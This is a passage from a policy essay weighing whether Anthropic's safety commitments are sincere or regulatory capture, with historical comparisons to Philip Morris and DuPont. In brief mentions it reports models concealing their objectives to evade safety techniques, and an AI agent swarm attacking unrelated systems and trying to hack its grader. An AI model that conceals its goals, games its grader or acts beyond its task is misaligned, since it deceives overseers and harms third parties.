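Leicht did not see bad faith in any of this. He wrote that someone who believed in AI's promise and feared its risks "would probably act about the way Anthropic acts". That is true, but someone skilled at faking those views would act in much the same way.

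Leicht thought principle was the easiest explanation for Anthropic's distance from the administration, and the alternative he considered was hope of political gain in 2028. When he wrote, Anthropic had not yet lost government contracts over its stance, and within months the president had issued an order against it. But the possible political gain has also come closer, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Leicht doubted that a company that expects AI to advance so quickly would wait for a distant election, but that objection is weaker if the wait is under a year. Still, in February nobody at Anthropic could have been sure of the midterm result, and a company counting on Trump's opponents would have had less need of Ballard Partners.

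### The promise to pause

In February 2026, the same month it refused Hegseth, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The RSP tied safeguards to what a model could do. Under the earlier version, if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause until they were. Keeping that commitment might one day have cost Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon's business.

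The revised policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic commits to reporting on the risks of its models and seeking outside reviews. It also separates what it will do on its own from what the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk low.

The company's reason was that pausing alone would achieve little if other developers carried on, and could leave less careful companies in the lead. Karnofsky, who defended the revision, accepted that society can't leave these decisions to AI companies. Some safety advocates replied that this concession was the most important point and deserved far more prominence. They also objected that an outside reviewer who calls a model dangerous can't make Anthropic hold it back.

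Anthropic's original promise to pause was looser than many people remembered. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the pause was only "implicit" in the first version of the policy, and that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Yet a longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

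*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also observes that every loosening of the policy came at a higher valuation. This proves little, because Anthropic's valuation has climbed so steeply that almost any change, strict or lax, would have come at a higher one. It is more useful to ask why the company deleted the commitment when it already had an escape clause. Using the clause might have required Anthropic to admit that a particular model had crossed the line and that it was going ahead anyway. Deleting the commitment in advance avoided that admission, although the company did so openly and was criticized for it.

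The promise to pause was always weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than it looked. It brought the company trust and recruits from the start, but would have required a sacrifice only if a model had triggered the pause. An insincere company could make the same promise if it were able to cancel before then.

Dropping the promise is only moderate evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, because a sincere company could also decide that pausing alone would do no good, much as a country might refuse to disarm alone. A sincere company would then work harder than an insincere one to get all companies to pause together, since it would still want a pause, while the insincere company would be relieved that one couldn't happen.

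Anthropic has also made any future pause much more expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. During a pause, Anthropic would have to keep paying much of that while its best model sat unused. A new promise to pause unilaterally would therefore be harder to believe than the old one, and an actual pause would be a very strong signal.

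### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its share-offering document, or S-1, public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. One of these is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

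The State of AI argues that these warnings deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones because a company is legally liable for what it tells prospective shareholders. It says that for five years, talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out. But investors may sue over a danger that a company left out, while they have little to complain about if it lists one that never arrives. A lawyer might therefore have advised Anthropic to include human extinction even without believing anything Amodei says about AI.

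The more specific admissions are harder to dismiss as legal caution, and a company using safety purely as a sales pitch would be reluctant to make them to customers. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline".

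The S-1's statements on regulation contradict Sacks's theory. Lansing quotes Anthropic as saying that the rules it supports could raise its compliance costs and "slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic also says regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than less open rivals. Investors would have welcomed news that Anthropic expected its proposals to hobble competitors, but companies don't advertise such plans in public documents, and "could" commits Anthropic to very little. Lansing also thinks being loudly self-aware about safety is good publicity.

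Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound normal in the same document, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It would accept evaluators working inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, with a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, investors are buying shares in a company that plans to achieve something it wants governments to keep under control.

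This doesn't show that the company lied to either audience, since it can believe that self-improving AI is dangerous, that someone will build it, and that Anthropic should get there first. But Anthropic had an unusual chance to prove its sincerity by telling investors plainly when it would give up their money for safety, and on Mowshowitz's reading it mostly didn't take it. He also notes that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, so new shareholders would have had little power to stop them from keeping such a promise.

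### What a reputation for safety is worth

How much we can learn from any of these acts depends on g, the commercial gain from looking careful. Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for its share offering. The quarrel with the Pentagon plainly didn't ruin the company, but the growth doesn't show that it helped, because nobody knows how fast sales would have grown without it.

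Demand was so strong that Anthropic ran short of computing power. A company in that position can sell a lost customer's capacity to someone else, so losing the Pentagon's business may have cost Anthropic less than the agreement was worth. This doesn't apply to the wider boycott, which could have driven away customers faster than Anthropic could replace them.

There is some evidence that customers care more about performance than principles. Revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He attributed the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models comparing less well with OpenAI's for a while. The company's reputation for safety had not worsened, but it did not prevent the slowdown. If customers do put performance first, g is fairly small and the refusal in February looks more like principle.

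Reputation may matter more as something a company can lose than as something it can gain. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand and warned that a failure by its AI agents could damage business customers' trust. Anthropic told investors that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

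Anthropic's reputation for safety probably helps it most in recruitment, since a few hundred researchers can determine whether an AI company succeeds. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation and later quit. He said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. People who join for that reason are also the most likely to leave, and to say why, if they think the company no longer takes safety seriously. Anthropic therefore has a business reason to keep some of its promises even if its leaders care only about money. As long as its researchers can leave, this makes it harder to tell whether the company is sincere or just shrewd.

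## How critics reacted when Anthropic called for slower development

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over AI safety concerns. Days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Safety advocates had long complained that Anthropic warned about an AI race while taking part in it, and Amodei conceded part of that complaint in the essay.

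The call also provided a rough test of whether critics were responding to Anthropic's position. If they were, safety advocates should have softened and accelerationists should have become more hostile. Their criticism should have stayed much the same if they would have attacked the company whatever it said.

The test works better on critics with moderate positions. Suppose the essay moved Anthropic from 30 to 50 on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a complete halt). A critic who accepts nothing above 5, or nothing below 95, would object both before and after, so the test could reveal little about Sacks and Elmore. A safety advocate whose minimum is 40 should stop objecting, and an accelerationist whose maximum is 40 should start. The result is also harder to interpret because Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October and its shares began trading in November.

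### What Amodei proposed in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

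He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step needs government help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

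Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He added that coordination would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A safety advocate might accept letting companies keep that advantage if it got all of them to join. An accelerationist could see the arrangement as a cartel, in which the leading companies compete less and all keep their positions.

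In the essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Yet in July 2023 he told senators that safety tests strict enough to slow the whole field might be necessary. One can reconcile these positions, since a delay caused by failing a test differs from a delay meant to buy time, but he didn't try to.

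Some sceptics already had an explanation before September. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, Scientific American noted that the company had filed confidentially for its share offering only days earlier. Sceptics could therefore read the proposal as a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing toward it. That would be an odd strategy, because Anthropic is at the frontier and would receive much of that attention.

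### Sacks's answer

By September Sacks was no longer AI czar and was chairing the president's council of science advisers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported his reply to Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that because they were the frontier, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". But he also said they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability.

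This accusation differs from the one Sacks made in 2025, when he said Anthropic was hurting startups through state laws. That was a complaint about entry barriers, while a cartel is closer to help in fixing prices, another of the favours on Stigler's list. Sacks did respond to what Amodei had proposed, though he reached the same verdict on the company.

Sacks's new charge is also stronger than his old one. SB 53 imposes almost no requirements on startups, but an agreement among the leading developers to limit their progress would reduce competition by design. Whether this would harm the public depends on how dangerous faster progress is, which Sacks and Amodei disagree about.

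Sacks's alternative also has problems. If Anthropic and OpenAI did "agree" not to build something, they might need the antitrust exemption he wants to deny them. If he meant that each company should decide alone, he has to answer Karnofsky's point that rivals would be delighted to see Anthropic slow down.

Product liability also can't fully deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer is worth, though it does expose developers to some risk. By late November they were facing lawsuits over loss of control, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Sacks was now opposing Anthropic's new view with something close to the one it had held in July 2024, when its letter on SB 1047 favored relying more on liability for actual harm and less on enforcement beforehand.

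He made weaker claims too. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. That theory is hard to refute because any sign of worry inside Anthropic can be read as part of the plot. Such a plot would also have been risky for a company about to sell shares, since Coxon told the public that competition made its safety work hard to protect.

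The rest of Washington was no more receptive to Amodei. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence", with neither Trump nor Congress in a hurry to act. Trump maintained that no regulation was needed. But the administration did take up some of the milder ideas. Amodei later credited it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord on superintelligence that advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

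Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who might have been expected to resist the essay, both responded favourably, although Musk had sided with Sacks against Anthropic a year earlier. Their support makes it less likely that the plan would have handicapped Anthropic's main rivals. It doesn't count against Sacks's cartel charge, because a cartel can benefit all its members. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) used the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to argue for pacing on accelerationist grounds.

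### Critics who wanted the government in charge

Two other critics belong to neither camp. One, Noah (2026), called Trump a fool in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The New Republic ran the piece under the heading "Regulatory Capture". Noah wanted more regulation than Sacks did and still feared capture, so people who favor regulation can also make the accusation.

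Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's concern came second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf sees the plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise whenever they get in its way.

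Karpf was most persuasive on the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argued that an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. He expected the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited.

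Karpf was less fair in saying that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory for other developers. He also gave too little support for his claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic. The claim fits a rule that would make rivals copy tests Anthropic already runs. But a limit on the rate of progress would restrict the fastest-moving developer most, and Karpf himself thought Anthropic was winning.

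Karpf and Sacks want nearly opposite things from the government, but both doubted the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example. Different standards can't easily explain why they agree. Karpf quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Some evidence counts against capture. The Future of Life Institute, a safety organization that campaigns against Anthropic, has cited a METR report as independent evidence that Anthropic's use of AI nearly doubled the speed of its AI development. An evaluator that publishes findings Anthropic's opponents can use isn't wholly captive, though investors might have read the same finding as good news.

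### The November sequel and the 14-day wait

The pacing ideas were too new to include in October's draft bill, according to the Cimino statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined what a law might contain, based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The law would let the government block risky training and require a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

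These proposals go well beyond disclosure. A year earlier, Stein-Perlman had complained that Anthropic basically opposed any regulation beyond transparency, but that no longer describes its public position. Miles had wanted Anthropic to say that it would be better if nobody were progressing toward superintelligence. Amodei only partly did so, calling for everyone to slow down but still considering a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

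Anthropic also took steps of its own. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

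The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concluded that he had been too generous and that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

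Some arithmetic supports him. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more model generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about enough by his own standard. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

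Amodei called the voluntary wait a "first small step" and an experiment. He could also argue that a longer wait would only let others take the lead, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

The voluntary steps don't seem to have worried investors. Parekh, citing Reuters, wrote that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, after dipping below the offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading can have many causes, but steps that investors respond to by buying shares are poor evidence that the company is putting principle before profit. Holding back finished models could become better evidence if it lasted long enough to reduce Anthropic's sales.

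*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review, said Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some safety advocates responded a little more favorably.

### Safety advocates who moved a little

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is closer to what the test predicts from a critic in the middle. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, commended Amodei for publishing his thoughts and called his essay a step in the right direction, but then set out two serious disagreements.

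One criticism was about how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he said little about international agreements. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so in his view the United States can't reduce the risk enough by slowing down on its own.

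The other was about a pause. Lifland wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that America is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland's plan has a fallback because he shares that concern. So the two differ mainly over how likely China is to agree and how much time safety research needs, and neither question is about Anthropic's motives.

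In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the plan principle by principle. He found it frustrating that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He had explained in October why people who know the same facts about Anthropic reach different conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the company is great if its approaches can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder. He thought a company could be the best of the alternatives and still be inadequate.

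That is a clear statement of the "different baselines" explanation, and Lifland's and Häggström's responses fit it. They acknowledged the direction of the change, or at least assessed its size, and then compared it with what they think the danger requires. The safety advocates therefore did respond to Anthropic's position, but the change fell so far short of their standard that they gave the company little credit.

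### The MisAnthropic Statement

Between the two essays, some of Anthropic's opponents from both camps signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

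The signatories are a mixture, as *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, signed alongside Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, also signed. So did Elmore, Samin, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Six days later the total had passed 1,000.

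The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, said in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" this coalition, which understates its role. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the center's own newsletter that it led the statement, and the site's contact addresses belong to the center.

The ending also has more than one version. The site urges people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". But Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published the same day, quotes a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The institute didn't explain the difference, but it probably quoted an earlier draft, since Constantin's report the next day matches the site.

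The change matters for the question of capture because the institute's version is a specific call for Anthropic to have less influence in politics. That would weaken the company's support for safety laws as well as its opposition to them, so a safety advocate might have hesitated to sign it. The published ending is vaguer and easier for everyone to accept.

### How well the charges hold up

The charge about recursive self-improvement is the best supported, mostly by what Anthropic told investors. The Future of Life Institute cites Anthropic's disclosures that Claude writes over 90 per cent of the company's code and that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

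In the November sequel, twelve days after the statement, Amodei described his "Race to the Top" as showing by example that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. He denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he conceded "a real tension", because the strategy works better for the leading company, and being ahead "also accelerates the field". His critics could accept almost all of his description and still say the strategy amounts to racing.

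Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause, so "quietly" is a poor description of that change. The word better fits some of the earlier changes in Samin's dossier.

The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic refused to back SB 1047 until legislators had stripped out key provisions. The company never formally backed the bill even after those changes, so the institute understated its own case. Tegmark's claim that Anthropic is "the most guilty" of all the AI companies over self-improvement is harder to defend, because it compares Anthropic with its rivals but nearly all his evidence is about Anthropic.

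### One accusation with two meanings

The signatories of this statement agreed that Anthropic's lobbying was self-serving, and on that charge the two sides reinforce each other. Before the statement, their attacks could have seemed to cancel out, since one side said Anthropic wanted too much regulation and the other said it wanted too little.

But the critics may not have meant the same thing by regulatory capture. The Center for AI Safety explained the charge by saying that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills, which is corrosive capture. An accelerationist or a distributor of open models is more likely to mean rules that keep competitors out.

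Suppose, using invented figures, that one signatory is 70 per cent sure that Anthropic wants rules to shut out rivals and only 10 per cent sure that it wants to weaken safety laws, and another holds the reverse opinions. Each is at least 70 per cent sure that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving, so both can honestly sign a statement making that general charge. But an outsider who trusts them equally and averages their views would give each specific charge only a 40 per cent chance of being true. A thousand people could therefore sign the general charge even if, on average, they think neither specific charge is likely to be true.

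Similarly, someone who thinks the danger of self-improving AI is nonsense can sign the sentence about it, because the sentence only describes Anthropic as someone who "warns" of it. Verdon need only agree that Anthropic doesn't act as if it believed what it says. People with such different views of AI can agree on about only one standard for judging the company, its own words, which explains why a joint text would concentrate on hypocrisy.

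They don't want the same rules. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and also signed, said Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for self-improving AI and push for binding legislation that makes its competitors stop too. Accelerationists would presumably fight that law. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety admitted that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". A legislator could therefore learn from the statement that Anthropic's proposals need careful checking, but not which clauses to change.

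### Interests and timing

Several signatories had something to gain. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, and now runs another AI company. Wolf's company benefits when developers choose open models over Claude. Authors' representatives signed too, and many authors object to how AI companies use their books. The safety groups compete with Anthropic for influence over officials, and sometimes for recruits.

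The Fields medallists have no obvious stake, but they have no special knowledge of what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for, so their names draw more attention to the statement without adding much evidence about capture. Samin knows the lobbying record far better, but he would have been expected to sign anyway.

The organizers plainly timed publication to coincide with the share offering. Tegmark told prospective investors to consider whether the return was "worth risking the lives of their loved ones". Publishing the day before trading began gave people little time to think it over but made headlines likely. Someone who sincerely thought Anthropic was misleading investors would also want to speak before those investors bought shares, so the timing doesn't show bad faith. The offering still raised more than $81 billion.

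Anthropic deserves the same allowance. Its June proposal came days after a confidential filing and its September essay came weeks before the public one, so sceptics can call both marketing. But a company that spends most of a year preparing to sell shares can hardly say anything important in that time without the timing looking suspicious. The November sequel is slightly less open to that suspicion than the earlier proposals, because the company had already collected the investors' money.

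## Earlier companies that asked for regulation and were attacked from both sides

Other companies have asked for regulation of their own products and drawn attacks both from competitors and from people who wanted stricter rules. In a few cases, lawsuits, a criminal trial or interviews later revealed some of what the company had been thinking. The record on Anthropic contains nothing comparable, so these cases help check what one can infer from its critics.

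### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and four other cigarette companies sued, and in March 2000 they won in the Supreme Court. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began saying publicly that it wanted some form of regulation.

In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone studied why the company wanted regulation, using internal documents that became public through the industry's 1998 settlement with 46 states. Of the more than 18,000 documents they found, about 3,000 were relevant. Philip Morris was mainly worried that its poor reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. In a poll it commissioned in 2001, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company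 fell from 50 to 35 per cent when they knew that it supported FDA regulation. The company also expected regulation anyway, and thought the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a Democratic one.

Philip Morris tested its explanations for supporting regulation in 12 focus groups before using them. Participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so the company planned to talk mostly about stability and predictability. A company that openly says a rule would be good for business may therefore have chosen that explanation because it tested well.

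The company publicly asked for "tough" but "reasonable" regulation, though its detailed terms were less tough. It didn't want the FDA to be able to remove all the nicotine from cigarettes or make them taste unappealing. It wanted text-only warnings covering a quarter of the pack, and it wanted to keep selling "light" cigarettes, which the National Cancer Institute had found were no less harmful than regular ones.

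Philip Morris set out its position in a white paper but left out an important term, which was that a 1965 law protecting the industry stay in place. The law prevented states from requiring their own warnings on packs, and courts had read it as blocking some lawsuits against the industry. When a senator's staff drafted a bill that would have repealed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill. Critics look for this kind of gap between public and private requests in Anthropic's lobbying, and in Philip Morris's case the lobbyist's own message proves the gap existed.

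Philip Morris also worked to look moderate. In one poll, it asked voters about two extremes: no further regulation of tobacco, or regulating the industry nearly out of existence. Fifty-three per cent agreed with the first and 41 per cent with the second. The company then offered a compromise close to what it wanted, and 70 per cent found it acceptable. It publicly described health groups as radical and rival tobacco companies as obstructive. One of its lawyers privately told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because their opposition would make the effort look less friendly to tobacco.

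The worked example with Bayes' rule used an assumed probability of 0.9 that a shrewdly positioned company would draw attacks from both sides. Philip Morris is a documented case of such a company, and it found some of the attacks useful. No similar evidence has become public about Anthropic, which lost government business because of its quarrel with the White House.

The bills that Philip Morris favoured in 2001 failed. In 2004 it endorsed a different bill, which several large health groups also supported. McDaniel and Malone suspected that the company knew this bill would fail too, but they had almost no documents from after 2002 and couldn't show why it had compromised. Congress passed a similar law in June 2009.

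Rival companies called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A longtime tobacco health expert quoted in *Thank You for Regulating* (2014) proposed calling an earlier version the "Marlboro Protection Act". R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next two largest companies, argued that the law would preserve Philip Morris's market share, The Washington Times reported in 2009. That share was 50.4 per cent in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. The column pointed out that advertising limits do little harm to Marlboro but could crush a smaller brand.

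Joel Nitzkin, who chaired a public health physicians' task force on tobacco, called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris". According to Landman, he objected that it protected cigarettes already on sale while making newer and possibly less harmful products harder to introduce. The final text supports his objection, since it exempted products on the market by 15 February 2007 from the approval that new ones would need. Yandle advised people to look for details such as exemptions for existing products.

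The law was still much stricter than what Philip Morris had asked for in 2001. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) criticized the law severely but also listed its strengths. The law let the FDA restrict advertising and order cuts in nicotine and other harmful ingredients. It also required large picture warnings and let states and cities regulate tobacco advertising again. The paper listed weaknesses too: the FDA could not ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero, the ban on flavourings left out menthol, states lost the power to set their own product standards, and the industry got three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

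Their deeper objection was that compromises with this industry had gone wrong before. In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. The rule looked like a defeat for the companies, but it helped them because it also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run to balance the advertisements. Those messages had been influencing people more than the advertisements did.

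Glantz and colleagues also complained that the supporters of the 2009 law had settled its basic terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and then failed to ask for more after the 2008 election.

Some of the law's benefits have been slow to arrive. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that the FDA proposed nine picture warnings in 2011, cigarette companies challenged them, and an appeals court struck them down in 2012. The agency finalized eleven new ones in 2020, but litigation was still holding them up at the end of 2022.

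The documents prove that Philip Morris acted out of self-interest, and no evidence now public that Anthropic did the same is nearly as strong. Even so, the 2009 law gave the FDA new powers, so in Carpenter and Moss's terms it looks like weak capture at most. Glantz and colleagues believed a better law was possible at the time, and anyone who agrees will judge this one more harshly. They also observed that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market.

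### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but meanwhile it lobbied against restrictions. Greenpeace's critique *Du Pont* quotes a 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

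In September 1986 DuPont changed sides and backed international limits on CFC production. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives two reasons. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing production would cause significant losses of ozone. But CFCs had also become a poor business. The United States had restricted aerosol uses in the 1970s, which left American producers with too many factories, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade.

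DuPont had already identified substitutes, which it expected to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the most common CFCs. At five times the old price, a company can lose four-fifths of its sales volume and still take in the same revenue. The substitutes were also difficult to make, so DuPont would have faced fewer competitors. But it had stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s because nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs.

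This way of profiting from regulation differs from raising rivals' costs, because the rule moved customers from a cheap product to an expensive one. A law requiring a safety test that only closed AI models could pass might benefit Anthropic similarly, since businesses that now download open models would have to pay a developer for access. As with CFCs, such a law might also protect the public if the cheaper product were more dangerous.

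DuPont faced pressure from both sides. European producers distrusted its change of position because they feared it had made a breakthrough with substitutes. They would accept limits only if production could keep growing. Environmental groups and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted CFCs gone within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by 2000.

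New measurements in March 1988 showed that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision that week. Maxwell and Briscoe don't dispute this, but they think DuPont had effectively made its choice in 1986, when it understood the commercial side very well. DuPont's head of external affairs also wanted the company to announce first and get most of the public credit.

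Giving up a product worth a billion dollars a year to its makers was a cheap signal for DuPont, because the product was only marginally profitable and probably on its way out. Anyone judging an AI company's sacrifice needs to ask what the company would have earned by not making it.

The plan worked less well than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and set limits on some of the substitutes. Electronics companies, whose purchases had been the most profitable part of the remaining CFC business, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. Once DuPont was committed to substitutes, it shifted from stressing the scientific uncertainties to the risks of delay. By 1991 it was urging the EPA to move faster.

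The public benefited. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy" and think regulators should look for more such coalitions. Their account of DuPont's thinking relies partly on interviews with its officials, who had reason to present the company well. If anything, this makes the evidence of a profit motive more convincing, because it did not flatter DuPont.

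### FTX and the crypto bill of 2022

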